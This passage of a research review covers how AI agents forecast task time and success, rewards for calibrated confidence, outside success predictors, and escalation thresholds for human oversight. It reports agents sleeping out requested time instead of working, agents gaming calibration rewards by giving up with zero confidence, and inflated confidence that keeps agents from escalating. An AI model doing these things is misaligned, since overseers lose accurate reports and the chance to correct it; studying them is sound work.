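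GPT-5's estimates rose with the actual times (a correlation of 0.55), but perhaps only because it gives longer estimates for jobs that sound difficult. Garikaparthi tested this with 11 pairs in which the job labelled harder was the faster one, though one pair was nearly tied. GPT-5 picked the slower job in only 2 of the 11. When GPT-5 was set to reason longer before answering, its overestimate fell from 7.8 to 3.8 times, because the extra reasoning slowed the work and brought the actual times closer to the estimates.

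GPT-5 and GPT-4o also each ran six further jobs that involved tools and several steps. GPT-5 finished each in 41 to 75 seconds, and its estimates were 6 to 26 times the actual times. GPT-4o finished two within 12 seconds, and its estimates for those were 11 and 15 times too long. Its other four runs each lasted about ten minutes, and its estimates for three of them were too short. The lengths of these four runs differed by no more than seven seconds, which suggests that a time limit cut them off. If so, the jobs would have needed longer than the recorded times.

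Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, repeated the question with current agents on longer work. They took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks and tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each in its own company's harness. One session forecast the time in minutes and another did the task without any limit:

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts too long | Average bias | Typical miss |
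|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 1.3 times too long | factor of 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 1.4 times too long | factor of 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3 times too long | factor of 3.8 |

The forecasts grew roughly in proportion to the actual times. Sol's main error was consistent overestimation, so dividing its forecasts by three would remove most of the bias. The same correction would help little with Fable and Astra, whose errors went in both directions.

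People usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. These agents overestimated, possibly because their training text describes how long such work takes people. In a smaller study with an earlier Fable model and Sol, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that the agents estimated a skilled human would need three to four times as long as they would. Sol, at least, still underestimated how much faster it was.

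### Working for a set time

A user who needs a result in an hour could also tell the agent to work for an hour. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this by adding an instruction to each task to work for a full 5 minutes, 20 minutes or some other period. Each agent did each task with three different periods, each usually four times as long as the one before.

GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. Fable typically missed by a factor of 2.9 and Astra by 1.2. When the researchers asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. Running Fable in OpenAI's harness and Astra in Anthropic's changed the results only a little, so the difference comes mainly from the models.

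Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, yet it could keep to a requested time almost exactly. An agent working to a deadline can check a clock and adjust as it goes, but it has to make a forecast before the work begins. At least with Astra, a user who needs predictable timing may do better to request a set time than to ask how long the work will take.

Agents that ran for the requested time did not always work for all of it. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 of Astra's on-time runs on tasks with tools. In 11 the agent was still making progress near the end, in 24 it rechecked earlier work, and in 14 it ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Asking for a longer run raised the score on only about a quarter of the tasks, but the gain could be large. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60.

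Agents can report elapsed time more accurately than they can forecast it, if the record of the run includes timing information. When Sol had its full session and was asked how long a finished run had taken, its answer was typically off by 7%. With timestamps and other traces of time removed from the transcript, its typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to a factor of about 2.6. The agents had been reading the time from the log and estimated duration poorly without it. Times read from the log are accurate enough for a supervisor, though a timer outside the agent is better.

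### Are agents simply optimistic?

Optimism doesn't explain all of agents' forecasting errors. Agents overestimate their chance of success, and the agents in the token studies mostly underestimated how many tokens the work would use. Both errors make a job look better than it is. Forecasts of time make it look worse, as when an agent expects a job to take 15 minutes and it takes 6.

Different models or tasks might explain some of the conflict. Bai and colleagues tested models from 2025 on code repair, while Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer models on a much wider mix of tasks. But the direction of the error also changes within a single study, in which GPT-4o greatly overestimated the duration of its shortest agent runs and underestimated most of its longest. Nobody has yet asked the same agent to estimate its chance of success, token use and time on the same set of tasks.

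Estimates that vary too little would produce that pattern, because an agent that always gives a middling figure will be too high on small jobs and too low on large ones, regardless of how confident it is. This explanation fits GPT-4o, OLMo3-7B and the forecasts of input tokens, which stayed in a narrow range. It doesn't fit the three agents in *AgentTime*, whose forecasts rose about as fast as the actual times.

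Another possibility is that agents judge their work by human standards. GPT-5.4's median run on SWE-bench Verified took about two minutes and used roughly a quarter of a million tokens or more. A person would need over ten hours to read that much text, but would not reread the same files at every step as an agent does. An estimate based on a human developer would therefore be too high for time and too low for tokens, which are the two errors the studies found. No experiment has tested this explanation, and it does not explain why agents overrate their chance of success.

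A supervisor can't correct every estimate in the same direction. Doubling them all to allow for optimism would bring many token forecasts closer to the truth, but Sol's time forecasts, already three times too long, would become six times too long. She needs a separate correction for each agent and each quantity, fitted to records of that agent's past use.

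## Where overconfidence comes from and what training changes

A supervisor can correct an agent's estimates without knowing why they are wrong, but a developer who wants the agent to give better ones needs some idea of the cause. Self-preference is probably not the main cause, since models overrate other models' patches too. Prompting a model to look for bugs helps only to a limited extent, because it can lower the estimates for good and bad patches alike. Researchers have proposed three other causes and several ways to correct the error through training.

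### Rewards for answering

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame overconfidence on the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose best guess has a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way, including SWE-bench, where an agent that reports it couldn't find the bug gets the same zero as one that submits a broken patch.

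They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test's instructions. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. An agent faces the same bet when it is offered a task it can decline. Developers could check a model's calibration by varying $t$.

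This argument explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it then reports 90% confidence. Right-or-wrong grading ignores stated confidence, so a model could guess and add "30% likely to be right" without lowering its score.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded it only for correct answers. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy hardly changed, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 to 0.46. After training, it answered 54% of these questions correctly, so its ECE would also have been 0.46 if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

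Rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse, but the ECE was already 0.40 before that training, so most of the overconfidence had another source. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model's first stage of training, on large amounts of text, should leave the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text roughly calibrated. A model can have such probabilities and still write "95%" whenever someone asks how sure it is.

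### Errors that add up

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 97% chance of being right. If errors are independent and any error ruins the task, it succeeds

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

of the time. An agent that feels 97% sure at every step, and reports 97% for the whole task, is then overconfident by 43 percentage points. Over 50 steps the success rate is 22% and the gap is 75 points. To finish 90% of its 20-step tasks, the agent would have to be right 99.5% of the time at each step.

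An agent's later steps may follow sensibly from an earlier mistake and so give no sign of it. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes how an early, uncertain decision, such as picking the wrong tool, can lead an agent to be highly confident in a wrong result. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also notes that one failed step often ruins a run, however confident the agent was about the others.

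The arithmetic no longer holds when an agent can recover. If it notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do harm, its chance of success over $n$ steps with accuracy $a$ becomes

$$\bigl(1-(1-a)(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

With the same 97% accuracy per step over 20 steps, repairing half of the errors raises success from 54% to 74%, and repairing 80% of them raises it to 89%. Coding agents can often recover because a failing test exposes the error and the agent can undo the change, but they can't recover from a misread requirement that no test covers or an email already sent to a customer. Where recovery is common, multiplying the step confidences underestimates the chance of success.

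Neglect of compounding can't be the whole explanation either, because models are also overconfident when there is nothing to compound. Barkan and colleagues found overconfidence on short programming exercises with a single attempt, and Damani and colleagues found it on single questions. Neglect of compounding might still add to the error on long tasks. If it does, overconfidence should grow with the number of steps among tasks of equal difficulty. This is hard to check because longer tasks are usually harder too. A more direct test would be to ask an agent for its confidence in each step and in the whole task, then check whether its confidence in the whole task is as low as its confidence in the steps implies.

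### Tools that always return something

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the effect depends on the kind of tool an agent uses. A search tool returns evidence that may be irrelevant or wrong, while a code interpreter runs a program and reports an error if the program crashes.

Their pilot study used one model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three set-ups: without tools, with tools it was merely told how to use, and with tools after reinforcement learning (training by reward) on their use. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three set-ups:

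| Tool and questions | No tools | Tools, prompting only | Tools, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: Natural Questions | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| Search: HotpotQA | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| Code: AIME 2024 | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| Code: AIME 2025 | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| Code: MATH-500 | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code, and the differences between the first and last columns are statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues' explanation is that a search nearly always returns some text, which a model takes as a sign that its answer is right. Code can crash, and a model is less likely to mistake a crash for success.

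The explanation is plausible, but the pilot doesn't isolate the effect of the tool. The two agents were trained differently, and they answered different kinds of questions, general facts for the search agent and competition mathematics for the code agent. The model also started out much more confident in its wrong answers in mathematics, so its confidence had more room to fall. Even after the drop, its confidence in wrong answers was 87% to 89%. A code interpreter may reduce confidence, but in a later experiment the trained code agent was about as badly calibrated on hard problems, with an ECE of 0.69 on AIME 2024, as the trained search agent was on HotpotQA, with 0.70.

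### A reward for honest numbers

If training on correctness alone leaves stated confidence free to drift, the obvious repair is to put the confidence into the reward. Damani and colleagues have the model give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and reward it with

$$R = y - (q-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The second term is the Brier penalty. A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81.

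Misstating confidence doesn't pay under this reward. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward works out to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model controls $q$, and its average score is highest when $q = p$. If it has a 40% chance of being right, it scores 0.16 on average with a stated confidence of 40%, and −0.09 with a stated confidence of 90%. Understating confidence lowers the average score as much as overstating it by the same amount.

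The model scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be correct. It could learn to avoid any penalty by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence, but each would score zero, which is always less than the $p^2$ an honest attempt scores.

Some proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best on average by stating its true probability, lack this second property. If the reward used the logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right would earn 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The deliberately wrong answer would earn more whenever the honest one had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

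Damani and colleagues compared the two rewards on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer. They also tested the models on six sets of questions that they had not trained on:

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
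| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy. Both discrimination and calibration improved, so the model had learned more than to lower its confidence on every answer. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar questions, though, the calibration error after training was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

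These results were for single answers. When Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with the same reward, accuracy fell in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The smallest agent's accuracy on Natural Questions dropped from 43% to 22%, while its ECE improved from 0.53 to 0.09 and its AUROC rose to 0.94. Calibration can improve while accuracy falls because an agent that gives a wrong answer with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated on that question.

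The formula shows why this can happen even though an honest attempt earns the most on average. When the agent has a 20% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns only 0.04 more on average than giving up, a difference that can easily be lost in noisy rewards. Cutting the Brier penalty to a third of its weight raises the advantage to about 0.15. Xuan and colleagues tried that weight and, separately, a reward that gives correct answers at least one point and wrong answers at most zero. With the second reward, the smallest agent got 46% of Natural Questions right and had an ECE of 0.30, much better than the 0.53 from ordinary training but much worse than the 0.09 it could reach by giving up.

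### Scoring confidence against how the run ended

An agent's confidence should be scored against how the whole attempt ends, not whether each step was right. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) used that final outcome to reward the confidence the agent stated at each step.

The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In each of 120 training rounds, it attempted four tasks six times each. The outcome of each attempt, success or failure, became the label for all its steps. A step earned credit if its attempt did better than the average of the six, and if its confidence was closer to the outcome than the group's average. The study tested four variants of this reward, each with an added term to keep the stated confidence values from bunching at the extremes or around one value. A control agent earned a reward for completing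 tasks and for writing its confidence in the required form, but not for the accuracy of that confidence.

| | Untrained | Control | Four calibration rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20% | 19% | 19–20% |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Success among the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |

The fall in expected calibration error is the most striking result but the least informative, because an agent can achieve it by learning that it usually fails. Only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts run longer. The agent's confidence averaged 48% before training and between 8% and 16% afterwards, which is much closer to that rate. Among the first three steps of attempts, 20% belonged to successes. Always reporting 20% confidence on those steps would give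 a Brier score of 0.16, and the trained agents did little or no better, scoring between 0.14 and 0.16.

The AUROC gains show that the agent also learned something about individual cases, mainly which tasks it would fail. Between-task AUROC in the first three steps rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, though only one variant's gain was statistically significant. Within tasks, no variant improved on the untrained agent by the criterion fixed in advance, but one did better than the control, so a small effect is possible.

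The training method probably favours learning which tasks are hard over learning which attempts will succeed. When all six attempts at a task fail, their outcomes don't distinguish them, so the reward only lowers the agent's confidence on that task, from the first step onwards. At that step, before the game had responded to the agent, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. A supervisor could use this early confidence to take a hopeless task away from the agent, but not to pick the best of six attempts.

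In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the agent did get better at telling successful attempts from failed ones. Within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain vanished over the full run. The share of games the agent completed also rose, from 15% to 26%.

The result for WebShop, a simulated online shop, was inconclusive. Training the agent on recorded runs raised AUROC across all steps from 0.46 to 0.85, the largest gain in any of the three environments. But in live runs, both the trained and the untrained agent succeeded so rarely that there were too few useful tasks to compare them. The 0.85 on recorded runs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a formula based only on how far the run had progressed and how much the agent had written reached 0.80. In ALFWorld and TextWorld, the same kind of formula did better than the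 confidence of the agent trained on recorded runs.

All the ALFWorld results come from one training run per variant, on a model far smaller than those companies use for long tasks. But they show that training an agent's confidence on outcomes need not lower its success rate.

### Predicting success from outside

A supervisor who can't retrain the agent can instead train a separate predictor on its past runs. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method of Zhang and colleagues, does this in three steps:

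1. It collects the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote during the run.
2. It condenses these into 48 numbers. Some describe how confidence changed from step to step, some how unsteady it was within a step, some the state of the first and last steps, and some the size of the run, such as the number of steps.
3. It fits a weight to each number using runs with known outcomes, and combines them through the same S-shaped curve as Platt scaling to give a probability of success.

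The model is deliberately simple, since each run costs money and most teams will have only a few hundred. On 100 to 400 runs, it had a lower average error than neural networks did, and its results varied less. The table compares the agents' stated confidence with the better of two versions of the method, which discards the less useful of the 48 numbers. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions from many fields:

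| | SimpleQA | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| ECE, outside predictor | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| AUROC, outside predictor | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, nearly all of the improvement is in calibration. The predictor learned that the agent usually fails there, but it was hardly better than the agent at telling which answers were right. On the other two sets, it was noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

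The predictor's probabilities are often badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, even when its ranking is still good. Zhang and colleagues trained a predictor on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. Its AUROC was 0.65, as good as that of a predictor trained on the exam itself, but its ECE was 0.50, compared with 0.03 for the other predictor. Its probabilities still reflected the success rate on the easier test. A few dozen outcomes from the new task might be enough to correct them. Between SimpleQA and GPQA, the ranking also got worse, and AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.63.

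A predictor trained on a mixture of seven datasets was better calibrated on GAIA than one trained on GAIA directly, even though GAIA's assistant tasks were not in its training data. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.12, compared with 0.14. But the predictor trained on GAIA ranked the runs better (0.69 against 0.65).

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* retested Holistic Trajectory Calibration with three small coding models working in a command shell, a database and a Python interpreter. The method ranked runs better than average token probability in all nine combinations of model and environment, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.80. The classifier that reads the model's internal state did better still in eight of the nine. Holistic Trajectory Calibration therefore works outside its original tests, but token probabilities leave out some of the information in the model's internal state.

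### Near the training data and far from it

All these repairs are based on past outcomes, but a supervisor will use them on new tasks. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what models learn when they train on their own results and how far that learning generalizes.

Researchers gave ten small open-weight models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering each question, a model predicted its accuracy, meaning the probability it would give to the correct option. The researchers trained the models on some topics and tested them on others. The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. Some of that gain may come from a change of method, because the trained models gave their confidence through a small added output instead of in words.

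The trained models had learned two different things. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, their confidence followed their accuracy. On science and medicine, where the test topics were further away, it followed their consistency more closely. Consistency measures how far a model concentrates its probability on one option:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}.$$

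Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is largest when the model spreads them evenly. Consistency is 0 for an even spread and 1 when the model assigns all the probability to one option.

For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, confidence on the medical questions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When the researchers tested arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, their confidence also switched to tracking consistency.

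Consistency is a reasonable guide to correctness when a model knows its subject, since a capable model that always gives the same answer is usually right. But it doesn't reveal errors that a model makes every time. For example, a model might give 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong. Its consistency is about 0.88 either way, because the formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that bases its confidence on consistency will be equally confident in both cases.

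Yax and colleagues observed this on the medical questions. Qwen3.5-9B assigned high confidence to many questions that it almost always got wrong, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing. To predict a lower accuracy, it would have had to detect that its top-ranked answer was wrong, in which case it would presumably have ranked another answer first.

A model can predict its own performance better on tasks close to its training data because it has seen its own results there. For example, it may have learned that it does badly on a certain kind of sum. Yax and colleagues compare this to knowing oneself from the outside. They found that this ability appeared later in training than consistency and didn't carry over to distant topics. The cost estimates that a small model learned on Sokoban also mostly failed to transfer.

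These were factual questions that small models answered without reasoning, so the result may not hold for agents. It does fit the ALFWorld result, where the agent trained on one game and got better at recognising which tasks it would fail in that game. It also suggests a limit for predictors that use token probabilities or internal states, since these may indicate as much confidence when a model repeats a mistake as when it is right. Such a predictor could still learn from past outcomes that the model does badly on a certain type of task.

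For the same reason, running an agent several times and taking its most common answer catches only errors that vary between runs. An agent that has learned the wrong name for a browser setting may write that name every time, with the same confidence. Checking the browser's documentation would expose the mistake on the first run.

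## When a wrong estimate changes the decision to act, escalate or stop

Checking an agent's work takes time, so whether a result is worth checking depends on how likely an error is and how much damage it would do. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) turn this into a rule for escalation. To escalate is to hand a decision or result to a human or a stronger model instead of acting on it.

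Let a review cost 1, and let an error that nobody reviews cost $R$, where $R$ is greater than 1. If a result has probability $p$ of being correct, accepting it costs $(1-p)R$ on average. Reviewing it costs 1 whether or not it is correct. Review is therefore cheaper when $(1-p)R > 1$, that is, when

$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{R}.$$

The threshold on the right-hand side is 50% when an error costs twice as much as a review, 75% when it costs four times as much, and 99% when it costs a hundred times as much.

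### When 73% leads to the wrong choice

In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, 35% of GPT-5.2-Codex's patches worked, but the estimates made after the run averaged 73%. If every patch had received an estimate of 73%, a supervisor couldn't tell the patches apart by their estimates and should give each one a 35% probability of working.

A probability of 35% calls for review whenever $R$ is above 1/0.65, or about 1.54. An estimate of 73% calls for review only when $R$ is above 1/0.27, or about 3.70. The estimate leads to the wrong choice only between those two values:

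| Cost of an error ($R$) | Threshold | Choice at 73% | Choice at 35% | Average cost of trusting the 73% | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | accept | accept | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 50% | accept | review | 1.30 | 1 |
| 3 | 67% | accept | review | 1.95 | 1 |
| 3.6 | 72% | accept | review | 2.34 | 1 |
| 4 | 75% | review | review | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | review | review | 1 | 1 |

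At $R$ = 3, the supervisor accepts every patch, with an average loss of 1.95, compared with 1 for reviewing them all. Raising the stakes to $R$ = 4 makes the same 38-point overconfidence harmless, because the supervisor then reviews even a patch rated at 73%.

This protection disappears as estimates approach 100%. If the stated probability $\hat p$ is higher than the true probability $p$, the supervisor chooses wrongly when $R$ is between $1/(1-p)$ and $1/(1-\hat p)$. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the run averaged 99%, but it succeeded on 22% of the tasks. If every estimate had been 99%, the supervisor would have wrongly skipped the review for any $R$ between 1.28 and 100. At $R$ = 50, her average loss per accepted patch would have been 39.

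Underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence, because a needless review adds a loss of at most 1, the loss assigned to a review, whereas wrongly accepting a result can add a loss of up to $R$.

### Does every bit of bias cost something?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that the expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias $\mu$, whether positive or negative. This seems to contradict the table, where a 38-point bias often adds no cost.

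Their proof assumes that tasks differ, with true probabilities of success spread over the whole range. If every estimate is $\mu$ too high, comparing the estimates with the correct threshold is the same as comparing the true probabilities with a threshold that is $\mu$ too low. Each further point of bias lowers that effective threshold past a few more tasks, which the supervisor then accepts when she should have reviewed them. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the extra cost per task is

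$$\frac{R\mu^2}{2}.$$

With $R$ = 4, a bias of 10 points adds 0.02 to the minimum loss of 0.875, and a bias of 38 points adds 0.29. Small biases add little because they change the decision only on tasks near the threshold, where accepting and reviewing lead to almost the same loss.

In the example, every task has a 35% chance of success. With $R$ = 4, the 38-point bias lowers the effective threshold from 75% to 37%, and no tasks lie between those values. If the bias were just over two points larger, the threshold would fall below 35%, and the average cost would jump from 1 to 2.6. The theorem is consistent with the example if it is read as saying that average cost never falls as bias grows, and rises only when the threshold passes tasks. A supervisor therefore needs to know how many of her tasks lie between the original and effective thresholds to work out how much a bias raises her average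 cost.

### What the oversight argument needs

Overconfidence weakens human oversight of agents only if four things are true:

1. A person, or the agent itself, uses the estimate to decide what happens next.
2. The error carries the estimate across the threshold.
3. Nobody has records of past outcomes with which to correct it.
4. A review could still prevent the harm.

If any of these is false, the overconfidence doesn't make that decision worse. A supervisor can ignore an agent's estimate, but many agents decide for themselves when to ask for help. For those agents, the argument depends on whether their stated confidence is related to how they act.

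### Do agents act on the confidence they state?

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts to write short programs. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and chose whether to accept. Its context included all its earlier contracts and their outcomes. The researchers drew the exercises from 271 that all the models could solve and 193 that none could, and arranged them so that half of the contracts were solvable. Over the 512 trials, a model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that accepted only the solvable contracts would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

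The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates. Nearly all their decisions fitted a rule of accepting contracts above some confidence threshold and declining those below it. The models were also risk-averse, with thresholds above the 50% that would maximise average profit. But they still accepted too many contracts because their estimates were too high.

By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about 50% of contracts and its profits had risen, even though its estimates were still far too high and did not separate solvable exercises from unsolvable ones any better. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also made large gains, mostly by accepting fewer contracts. GPT-4.1 kept accepting at nearly the same rate and earned roughly nothing.

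A model can earn more without better estimates by being more selective about the contracts it accepts. Its average profit per offer, in dollars, is half the difference between the share of solvable contracts it accepts and the share of unsolvable ones. If it accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 80% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 7.5 cents per offer. If it becomes more selective and accepts 70% and 30%, it earns 20 cents, even though its ranking of the contracts hasn't changed. Sonnet 3.5 made up for its inflated estimates in a similar way, by requiring a higher estimate before accepting a contract, so its overconfidence did less damage than its estimates alone would suggest.

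Barkan and colleagues take the match between estimates and decisions as a sign that the models report their confidence reliably, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Each model wrote its estimate and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen a decision to fit the estimate. The researchers also fitted the acceptance rule to the same decisions it was meant to explain. A model that accepts 95% of its contracts will match some such rule at least 95% of the time, whatever estimates it gives.

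In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) avoided the first problem by asking for probabilities and decisions in separate prompts. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they collected 16 answers, including a stated probability, bets at various odds and decisions under various costs of error. They tested whether a single hidden number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict held-back answers.

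For the most capable models, the stated probability ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly. On its own, it gave over 90% of the predictive power that the researchers got from all the other answers together. It did much worse for weak models, whose decisions were also less consistent with each other.

Even a model whose confidence predicts its decisions may apply the wrong threshold. Smolin and Wilder told models to act above a given probability, or gave them costs or betting odds that implied the same threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models they examined closely, came closest to the given thresholds. Weaker models missed them and often required more confidence to act when the same decision was worded as a bet.

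These were beliefs about patients, players and experiments, not about the model's own chance of success, and each case called for a single decision. The result supports the idea that a strong model's stated probability and its choices have a common source, but it doesn't show that an agent 40 steps into a job will stop when its confidence drops.

In other experiments, models' stated confidence left out information that they used in their decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and separately asked them to diagnose the patient or defer. If the stated probability contained all the information a model used, also knowing its decision would not help predict the patient's condition. It did help in all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset. Knowing the decision reduced prediction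 error by an average of only 5% to 6% for the strongest models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

There is also causal evidence, but it concerns the model's internal state, not the confidence score it writes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of activity in Gemma 3 27B that distinguished confident answers from unconfident ones. Strengthening or weakening that pattern moved the share of questions the model declined to answer between 7% and 66.5%. Stated confidence also helped predict when four models would decline, even though it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests a possible explanation. Stated confidence may mainly reflect how committed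 a model is to its answer, so it would predict what the model does better than whether the model is right.

Some evidence suggests that models don't always act on their confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models whose stated confidence was useful still kept answering when wrong answers carried heavy penalties. They lost more than they would have by declining whenever their stated confidence was too low. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found that confidence measured on fixed sets of questions didn't match what models did in interactive settings, which are closer to agents' work.

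Confidence can also affect a decision when it isn't justified. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) stopped nine open-weight models at the end of their reasoning and inserted a sentence saying either that the model felt confident in its answer or that it didn't. The models then chose whether to answer or call a tool for help. They called for help more often after the sentence of doubt than after the sentence of confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. A decision counted as right if the model called for help on a question it got wrong alone, or answered without help a question it got right alone. Only 42% of the changed decisions were right, close to the roughly 40% expected from changing decisions at random.

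The first condition of the oversight argument therefore holds fairly well for single decisions by capable models, though the studies disagree about penalties and interaction. When a model acts on its confidence, an inflated estimate can keep it from asking for help. A developer can't fix this just by making the model express more doubt, because the model may then ask for help on the wrong tasks.

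### How much confidence models require

A wrong estimate changes a model's decision only if the error moves the estimate across the model's threshold for acting, and models differ greatly in the threshold they use when they aren't given one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this in eight models from four families, using records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, abusive comments and film preferences. For example, a model predicted whether a guest would keep a booking. In a second turn, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

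To separate a model's threshold from its opinion of itself, the researchers told it how accurate a simple rule had been in similar cases, such as a rule that was right about 91% of loan applicants with high credit scores. They varied this accuracy and fitted a line to the escalation rates. The accuracy at which the line crossed 50% is the model's implicit threshold. The last column below converts it into the cost of an error that would justify it:

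| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none high enough |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the rule were always right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, since the models hadn't yet been told how serious an error would be. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an agent that acts far more readily, and it couldn't have predicted this from the models' size or family.

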